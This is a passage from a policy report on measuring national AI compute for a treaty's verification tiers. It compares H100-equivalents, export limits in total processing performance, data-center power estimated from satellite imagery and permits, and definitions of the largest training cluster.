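The difference between the last two rows must come from chips like the imaginary one above. If every chip doubled its speed at 8 bits, each H100e would correspond to 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 16-bit speed. For systems with no faster 8-bit mode, the figure is 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Dividing each country's total 16-bit speed by its total H100e gives 1.07 × 10¹⁵ for the United States, close to the first figure, and 1.73 × 10¹⁵ for China. So most of China's H100e, perhaps three-quarters, belong to systems that the catalogue records without a higher 8-bit speed.

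Some of those systems may really lack one. But Pilz and colleagues also say that Chinese announcements often leave out the chip type and state a speed without its precision, so missing data may explain part of the gap. If they had converted at 16 bits, China would have had about 190,000 H100e instead of 110,000. In TPP the ratio would stay near 4.8. A treaty therefore has to specify the precision in its text, or a state could choose whichever one lowers its total.

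The catalogue also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing speed. It includes at least a fifth of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of the million or so H20s then thought to have been made for China. Pilz and colleagues consider the country shares broadly representative, partly because their total for China was consistently 10 to 20% of an estimate by the market research firm IDC, but they warn that adding one system can noticeably change the distribution. Epoch AI has since stopped updating the catalogue. Its newer estimates, based on customs data, put the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of roughly 7.

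Measuring compute by power also changes a state's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's database of chip owners, puts China's share at about 11% in gigawatts. The 1.12 million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten quote for China would be under 6% of some 20 million. Slower chips need more electricity to reach the same total speed, so a state that depends on them has a larger share when compute is measured in gigawatts.

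### Peak speed and achieved speed

Chips don't sustain their peak speed through a training run because they spend time waiting for data from their own memory and from other chips. To calculate how large a system a known training run needed, Pilz and colleagues assume the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed.

The percentage of peak speed that a state achieves depends on its hardware and software, so it can affect how states rank. If every state achieved 40%, the ranking would be the same as at peak speed, and a treaty could ignore the difference. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged it less useful for large-scale training. Pilz and colleagues expect that Chinese chips may also fall short of their advertised speeds, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. A weak network between the chips has a similar effect, but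 operators can replace it for about 10 to 20% of the cost of the whole system, so it would be unwise to put a state in a lower tier because of it.

Memory is harder to account for. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed, but it can match the H100 on some inference tasks because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Pilz and colleagues recommend FLOP/s for judging training and bytes per second of memory bandwidth for judging inference. Epoch AI agrees that its H100e figures are most accurate for training. That is an advantage in a metric meant to track frontier training, but only as long as computing speed remains the limit on training.

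The H20 also shows how chip designers respond to a limit on speed. Its speed is a seventh of 15,840 TPP, or roughly 2,300, well below the main American export threshold of 4,800 TPP per chip that Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) describes. Nvidia reduced the computing speed, which the rule limited, but kept the unrestricted memory. A state that made its own chips could do the same under a treaty that limited only speed.

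The sum also assumes that four slow chips are as good as one chip with four times the speed. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang relied on this assumption when he argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI and could simply use more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia supports this reply. It projects that Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold.

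A treaty could in principle measure the work that chips actually do, but ChinaTalk's attempt to estimate China's compute that way shows how sensitive the result would be to the assumed share of chips in use. ChinaTalk calculated that China's inference workloads need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Assuming that deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs at least 431,000 H100e for inference, plus 128,000 for training. ChinaTalk divided this installed minimum of 558,000 by 20%, its estimate of the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, to get 2.8 million H100e. Using 10% gives 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million.

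The result almost equals ChinaTalk's separate supply-side total of 2.7 million, but it appears to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already include them before the division by 20%. About 271,000 chips are at work at any moment, with 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million, about half the supply-side total.

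Peak speed is a better basis for tiers than utilisation. Inspectors can look it up on a specification sheet once they know the chip model, whereas utilisation changes from hour to hour and an operator can lower it by leaving chips idle before an inspection. Tiers should also reflect what a state could train if it chose to, and peak speed measures that more closely.

### Thresholds that hardware overtakes

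A threshold fixed in FLOP/s captures more states every year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100e. At that rate, a state that starts at a tenth of the threshold and keeps its share of world capacity will cross it in log 10 / log 3.3, or about 1.9 years. A state's total can also grow without additional chips. Pilz and colleagues put the general improvement in 16-bit speed at 1.38 times a year, so replacing old chips with the same number of new ones would double the state's total roughly every two years.

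Epoch AI's database of data centers lists 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site today. That is more than all the American systems in the March 2025 catalogue combined.

Negotiators could set the threshold as a share of world compute. Pilz and colleagues used a similar moving threshold to decide which systems to include: when a system started operating, it needed at least 1% of the leading system's speed. That threshold was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A treaty might put every state with more than 1% of world compute in its top tier. At the end of 2025, the cutoff would have been about 200,000 H100e.

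A relative threshold keeps the number of heavily inspected states manageable, and it suits a treaty that is mainly about rivalry between the leading states. It works poorly for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because the compute needed for such a model does not rise when other states buy more chips, and it falls as algorithms improve. The parties would also need a reliable world total before they could assign any state to a tier, and a state's tier could change because other states built more computing capacity.

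### Operating and announced capacity

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (TRG Datacenters, 2025), a ranking by an American data-center company, put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, far ahead of China. It credited the country with 23.1 million H100e on about 188,000 chips. The newspaper The National (Combs, 2025, *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*) and the chart publisher Voronoi (2025) repeated the result.

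The figure cannot describe working hardware, because it implies 123 H100e per chip and a B200 is worth about 2.5. TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's table of computing clusters, and the planned sites in that table account for almost all of the total. The table lists 20 million H100e for the second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. It lists 2.5 million for the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project planned for 2029, and 250,000 for the first phase. A cluster planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 has 55,000. These four entries total 22.8 million H100e, and none was operating.

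The strange chip count has the same explanation. Epoch AI estimated the two largest entries very roughly from their announced power capacity and completion dates, and listed no chips for them. The other two account for 155,000 of the 188,000 chips. The total also counts some capacity more than once, because the Stargate phases are part of the 5-gigawatt campus.

France also ranks high because the ranking counts planned sites. TRG Datacenters lists it with 2.4 million H100e and 989,000 chips, the second-highest chip count in the world. Five planned French sites in Epoch AI's table, one by the cloud company Fluidstack and four by its competitor Sesterce, account for about 2.4 million H100e and 960,000 chips.

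China came seventh with 400,000 H100e. Voronoi attributed this to old processors, but the main reason is that the ranking compared other countries' plans with mostly undisclosed Chinese systems. Counting announcements raises the rank of states that publicise their projects. Under a treaty, a state that wanted a lower tier would stop announcing its projects.

Tiers should therefore depend on operating capacity, plus chips in storage that the owner could install quickly. Planned capacity is still useful as a warning. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives In The Middle East* reports that a 2025 agreement with the United States allowed the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies. At 2.5 H100e per chip, a full year's quota would be 1.25 million H100e. An agency that learned of such an increase only after the chips were running would be inspecting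 the country at the wrong tier for months.

### Export limits in total processing performance

The United States has already set national limits on aggregate computing speed. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted how many advanced chips most countries could import. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the cap as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 for governments that signed an arrangement with Washington. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the allocations in TPP, so the cap accounted for faster chips without an amendment. Fifty thousand H100s come to about 790 million TPP, an allowance that would have covered only about 20,000 B200s.

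However, the rule decided which countries to cap based on trust, which hardware measurements cannot capture, rather than on this metric. It exempted 18 allies by name, including France, and barred countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. All other countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, were capped. A French company could buy without a national limit, however much compute France already had.

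BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A draft from early 2026 came closer to grading by quantity. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval, while larger purchases would have required disclosure of business activities and possibly on-site inspections by US officials. For 200,000 chips or more for one operator in one country, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances. At 2.5 H100e per chip, these thresholds equal 2,500 and 500,000 H100e. No other government plan has come as close to verification tiers based on compute, although the draft graded purchases rather than states. The US government withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

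The rule that formally replaced AI Diffusion, effective 19 November 2026, uses both methods. It requires a licence for chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s as the equivalent of that threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting capacity between buildings. But the rule again selects countries by list. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it adds licence requirements for Malaysia, the Emirates and four other countries, each with exceptions for certain companies.

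### Standard displacement in the Washington Naval Treaty

An older treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, did give each state a total in an agreed unit. The United States and Britain could each have up to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Navies had weighed ships in different ways, so the treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a complete ship, crewed and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Because fuel was excluded, navies with oceans to cross did not have to give up armour for range. H100-equivalents similarly make different machines comparable, but they leave out memory and networks, which are also useful.

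The parties still understated their ships' tonnage. Italy declared its Littorio-class battleships at 35,000 tons, but they displaced more than 40,000. Its Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton cruiser limit by well over 1,000 tons. The United States listed the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons, the maximum for such ships, and justified about 3,000 more by interpreting a clause that allowed existing vessels extra protection against air and submarine attack. The treaty had no inspections, and a foreign observer could measure a ship's length far more easily than its weight.

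An understatement of 15 or 20% mattered when ships were built right up to the limit, but it would rarely change a state's tier if the thresholds were a factor of ten apart. However, the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit conversion changed China's total in the 2025 catalogue by about 70%, so a compute treaty with a loose definition would allow much larger errors without anyone making a false declaration.

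### Latest totals

Estimates for the United States and China are good enough to separate the two, while the other three states have no reliable operating total.

| State | H100e, around the end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 14 million | 72% of chips sold worldwide |
| China | about 2 million | 10% of chips sold, and direct counts |
| France | unknown, probably below 500,000 | an estimate for the whole European Union in March 2025 |
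| United Arab Emirates | unknown | only planned sites have published totals |
| Malaysia | unknown | partial chip counts |

The American figure comes from applying Epoch AI's customs-based share to the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of those were running, so the American total in operation was nearer 9 to 12 million. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. Their share is also about 14 million H100e, but it includes their data centers abroad and excludes other American owners.

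For China, ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases, domestic chips and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Its better-known total of 2.7 million also includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. China's own figure is lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits for June 2025, a figure given at an official conference and equal to the speed of about 800,000 H100s. IDC projected 1,037 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the end of the year, or just over a million H100s. Smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk puts at about 450,000 H100e, could explain more than half of the difference between IDC's projection and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

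Pilz and colleagues recorded 50,000 H100e for the European Union in March 2025 and think true national totals are five to ten times their figures. That puts the Union's total, including France's share, at 250,000 to 500,000 H100e, though it has probably grown since. All countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's compute, or 3.6 million H100e.

A better figure for Malaysia may soon be available. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

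## Measuring data-center power capacity

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power better than any of its other properties. Ten thousand H100s turn about 10 MW of electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or next to the building, where satellites can photograph it. Treaty members could therefore add up the megawatts of each state's data centers instead of counting its chips or adding up their speeds. But a megawatt can power new chips, old chips or machines unrelated to AI.

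### Four quantities measured in megawatts

The grid connection is the power a utility has agreed to deliver to a site. Total facility power is the most the whole site can use, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power capacity is the part available to the computers. Power draw is the amount a meter measures at a given moment.

Peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total facility power to its IT power capacity, which is the power available to its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of AI data centers, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless there is better evidence. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs 120 to 140 MW in all. Epoch AI puts the 99 sites in the database at 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. Average power consumption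 at these sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

The capacity of a data center's grid connection excludes electricity that the operator generates on site. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was delivering 150 MW to Colossus, a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. xAI was also running gas turbines there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, and aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

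IT power capacity is the best basis for a tier metric because it tracks the installed chips most closely. Power drawn, like utilisation, falls when an operator leaves chips idle. Total facility power includes cooling, so a hot country would have a higher total than a cool one with the same computers. Outsiders cannot observe IT power capacity directly, though, and have to calculate it from the equipment outside the building.

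### Estimating power from outside

An analyst first looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The next step is to identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. It then calculates:

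IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for these towers. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 211.7 MW under the industry's conversion of 3 gallons per minute to one "ton" of cooling (4.396 kilowatts).

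Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. The model's results fall between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as known chip numbers, but Epoch AI had already adjusted the model to fit those references. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Such errors would partly cancel out in the total for a country with fifty sites but not for one with two, which is a more likely situation for a state near a lower threshold.

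Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Permits and utility records help correct these errors. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit that states the number and size of their backup generators. Operators often size the backup to match the site's peak power, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. In 2024, the Memphis utility published a satellite image that labeled two of Colossus's substations as 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation,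 similar in size to the larger one, would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later statements broadly confirmed this. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared figures from six sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

These records are patchy even in the United States. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that no public queue of planned data centers is available to download, and that developers often operate through obscure holding companies for as long as possible. Elsewhere, permits may not be online. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states could obtain a rival's grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with their own devices. They warn that such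 measurements are coarse and may reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite analysts who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth to judge whether the growth figures were exaggerated.

Analysts can also use images to check announcements. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a data center in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each, due to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by complete steel structures. The company has since moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

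It is harder to tell from an image whether a finished building is in use. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI relied on water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked in front and the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. Thermal images may eventually give better evidence. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves its use on data centers to future research.

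### The smallest site that outsiders can detect

The main evidence on size comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

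Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure by comparing the cooling equipment a site needs with what ordinary American commercial buildings have. They caution that the figure rests on this one study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

| Site | Power | Typical cooling | Same equipment on ordinary buildings |
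|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings |

A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 m², and large cooling towers are unusual on such a small building. At 1 MW, a site has the same equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, but smelters, chip factories and paper mills have one too, and millions of American businesses could account for a load of 100 kW.

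The Federation of American Scientists, however, doubts that analysts can reliably find even the largest data centers, of 50 to 100 MW or more, without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. This is compatible with Clymer's finding if the program only had to recognise a data center in a given picture, while an agency would have to search a whole country. Clouds also often block the view in rainy regions.

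These power estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal and stress that the whole range is very uncertain. One such site could decide a state's tier if the threshold were 100,000 H100e, but probably not if it were several million. Tiers based on outside estimates of power therefore need thresholds well above the largest site that a state could plausibly hide.

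Epoch AI's database shows how much of the world's compute a small private team can locate. It launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, covering 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's compute, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten still quote. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites with 44%. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Coverage tripled in a year, which suggests that the original figure was low more because of limited effort than because of limits in the method. But most of the sites are in the United States, where records are best, and the database largely leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could together hold a significant amount of compute.

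### Converting megawatts into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing megawatts by the power needed per chip, as it did for CoreWeave. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, it assumes that a chip and its share of servers, networks and other equipment together need 1.74 times the power of the chip alone. A hall with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 57,000 chips that use one kilowatt each. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the hall has about 144,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

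OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's figures as follows. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

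From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold and its computing speed about 17-fold, so each megawatt supported about 1.8 times as much compute by the end. A treaty threshold of 100 MW would have corresponded to about 52,000 H100 equivalents with OpenAI's 2023 chips and 92,000 with its 2025 chips.

However, nobody measured that improvement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates the H100e figures from the power figures, the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and an assumed mix of chip generations, so dividing one column by the other only recovers the assumed efficiency. As a partly independent check, dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible hourly prices gives a broadly similar amount of compute.

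OpenAI did not specify whether its power figure was for IT power or total facility power, and Epoch AI assumed IT power. If OpenAI meant total facility power, its compute at the end of 2025 would be up to 30% lower, or about 1.2 million H100e.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*, along with its figures for the two largest sites, show that compute per megawatt also depends on who makes the chips.

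| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | mainly Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

Some of these compute figures again depend on assumptions about the chips inside. Even so, the table suggests that using one conversion factor for all states would put some of them in the wrong tier. A factor of 1,000 H100e per megawatt would make Horinger's compute appear more than twice as large as it is, and Colossus 2's about 15% too small. The parties could agree on a separate factor for each chip model, but they would then have to know which chips each site has. An agency with that information could add up the chips' speeds directly instead of converting from power.

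### Cloud servers, cryptocurrency mines and scarce chips

Most data-center electricity does not go to AI chips. CUDO Compute, a cloud company, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centers worldwide consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the AI chips sold by early 2026 needed a little over 10 GW, roughly a fifth of that average. A treaty that counted every data center would therefore mainly measure websites, storage and office software, and it would place states that host many ordinary cloud sites in too high a tier.

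Analysts can exclude some ordinary data centers because AI chips need denser cooling. Epoch AI counts only two of the Horinger campus's three zones as AI data centers because the third lacks the cooling capacity that AI requires. This approach is limited for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans whether or not they contain AI chips.

Cryptocurrency mines are another source of false positives. According to American government figures quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten, 137 mining sites in the United States have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and single sites reach 500 MW. At one kilowatt per H100e, this capacity would be counted as 10 million H100e, about the total for all AI chips running in the country at the end of 2025. The treaty would have to exclude specialised mining machines, because they perform one fixed calculation and cannot train AI models. To identify them,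 outsiders would need more evidence than the size of the electrical load, such as an inspection or possibly the pattern of power use over time.

The metric is least accurate for a state that has plenty of electricity but cannot get enough good chips. China is the main example. Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5% of its compute. It may also have unused capacity, because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding data-center district are reportedly occupied.

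Better chips elsewhere may not narrow this gap. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger will add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e in early 2028, using Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. At about 270 H100e per megawatt, the building would lower the site's average from 476 to about 400 while American sites keep improving. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the same chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that would eventually use around a gigawatt, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. At Epoch AI's implied speed of about half an H100e per chip, the first 160,000 would provide about 78,000 H100e. The completed site could have almost as much power capacity as Colossus 2 but less than a quarter of its compute.

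Power capacity that has no chips yet is arguably still worth counting. A large data center takes 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, whereas CoreWeave needed only weeks to install chips. A state with empty, powered buildings could therefore increase its compute quickly if export controls were relaxed or its own factories produced more chips. Like announced projects, spare power capacity gives early warning of such an increase, but it is harder to fake.

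A threshold in megawatts would also go out of date more slowly than one in FLOP/s. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The power record has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and the computing record by about 3.3.

### Self-reported power in the European Union

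The European Union already requires operators to report their data centers' energy use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the information they must send to a European database. EUDCA, the European trade association for data centers, says the requirement covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power and that the first reports were due on 15 September 2024.

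Most operators did not comply in the first round. About 770 data centers reported, roughly 36% of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission had only an estimate of more than 2,000 eligible sites, not a complete list to check the reports against.

Part of the problem was administrative. The rules depended on national laws, which varied. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* says the Irish government was criticised for failing to collect the information properly. Uptime Institute, which advises the data-center industry, reports private disputes over confidentiality, definitions and responsibility for compliance. Cloud companies, firms that rent out data-center space and companies with their own server rooms wanted different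 things and could not agree on a position.

The 36% is a share of sites, so the reports may cover a larger or smaller share of the EU's total data-center power. It also comes from the first year of an environmental rule. But these operators had much less reason to conceal their capacity than a state that fears a rival, and nearly two-thirds of sites still went unreported. A treaty agency would need its own list of sites before it could rely on national declarations. The list would be much shorter if the reporting duty began at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

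### Power figures for the five states

CUDO Compute cites an estimate that the United States accounted for 45% of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024. That is about 187 terawatt-hours, or an average of 21 GW. The Federation of American Scientists cites an industry institute's estimate that data centers use 4 to 5% of American electricity and will use 9 to 17% by 2030. If the United States has the same share of the world's AI power as it has of AI compute, 72%, its AI chips needed somewhat more than 7 GW in early 2026, well under half of the electricity its data centers used.

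Europe 2031's forecast puts China's share of AI power at 11%, which implies a little over 1 GW in early 2026. This is probably too low, because the share is based on chips whose owners Epoch AI could trace and would miss many smuggled ones. Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger alone have 170 MW of capacity.

The United Arab Emirates plans much more capacity than its current construction suggests. The Ajman site would have 100 MW when complete, one-fiftieth of the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. In Malaysia, Epoch AI's database includes two sites in the state of Johor, both run by DayOne. The disclosure rule announced in November 2026 should eventually produce a national total.

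The EU reporting duty covers French operators, so the European Commission should already have figures for some of the country's sites. A total based on those reports would include every kind of data center above 500 kW, whether it runs bank servers or AI clusters.

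## Measuring the largest single cluster

A national total of chips, speed or megawatts does not show whether a state can bring its hardware together to train one model. The size of its largest cluster is a more direct sign. The case for using it as the tier metric has three steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly and often.
2. The largest such set of chips in a state therefore limits the largest training run that the state can complete in a given time.
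3. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, so the size of that set is the best sign of a state's potential to train at the frontier.

The trend since 2010 fits this argument. Pilz and colleagues find that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, mainly because developers built larger AI supercomputers. Scher and colleagues consider their agreement verifiable partly because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

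Developers put these chips close together so they can exchange results quickly during training. Groups of chips process different batches of data, then combine their results before any group starts the next step. Over slow links, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that a single site lets technicians maintain all the hardware and helps the system recover from breakdowns. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours.

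### Where one cluster ends

A treaty needs a rule for deciding which chips belong to the same cluster. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 required owners to report any cluster that was in one data center, had links of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and was capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify a precision, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s if measured at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

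The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Rahman also work. The treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more than 16 H100e that meets at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, the links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are networked to perform work together. Two rooms in different cities can form one cluster under this definition, but not under the executive order's.

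| Definition | Location | Network | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | one data center | over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| MIRI | same place, unless a network condition applies | over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work | more than 16 H100e |
| Pilz and colleagues | one contiguous campus | no fixed speed | 1% of the leading system |
| Epoch AI's data centers | buildings usually within 10 km | none | none stated |

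If Anyone Builds It gives several reasons for the limit of 16 in its notes on the treaty. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. The treaty would let its agency lower the limit to 8 if necessary.

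These reasons support regulating a single cluster, but they do not apply to sorting states into tiers. Almost any country with a well-funded university could exceed 16 H100e, so a threshold that low would put nearly every state in the same tier. The executive order's threshold was at least 3,000 times higher and would separate states much better. MIRI's three conditions are still useful because drafters can combine them with any minimum size.

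The choice of definition matters most at the largest sites. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at 1.475 million H100e, but it counts all the buildings on a campus whether or not they share a network. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a company filing that describes a first cluster of about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s and a later expansion of at least 220,000 more. Each of the first two clusters has about 278,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the site's present total. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. Outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceXAI can link the clusters so that they work together. If it cannot, the figure for the whole campus overstates the largest cluster several times over.

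### How cluster size limits a training run

The size of a run, *C*, is the number of chips *N*, times the peak speed of each chip *s*, times the fraction of that speed they achieve *u* (their utilisation), times the duration in seconds *t*:

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of 990 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation (10⁵ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶). Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would double the total.

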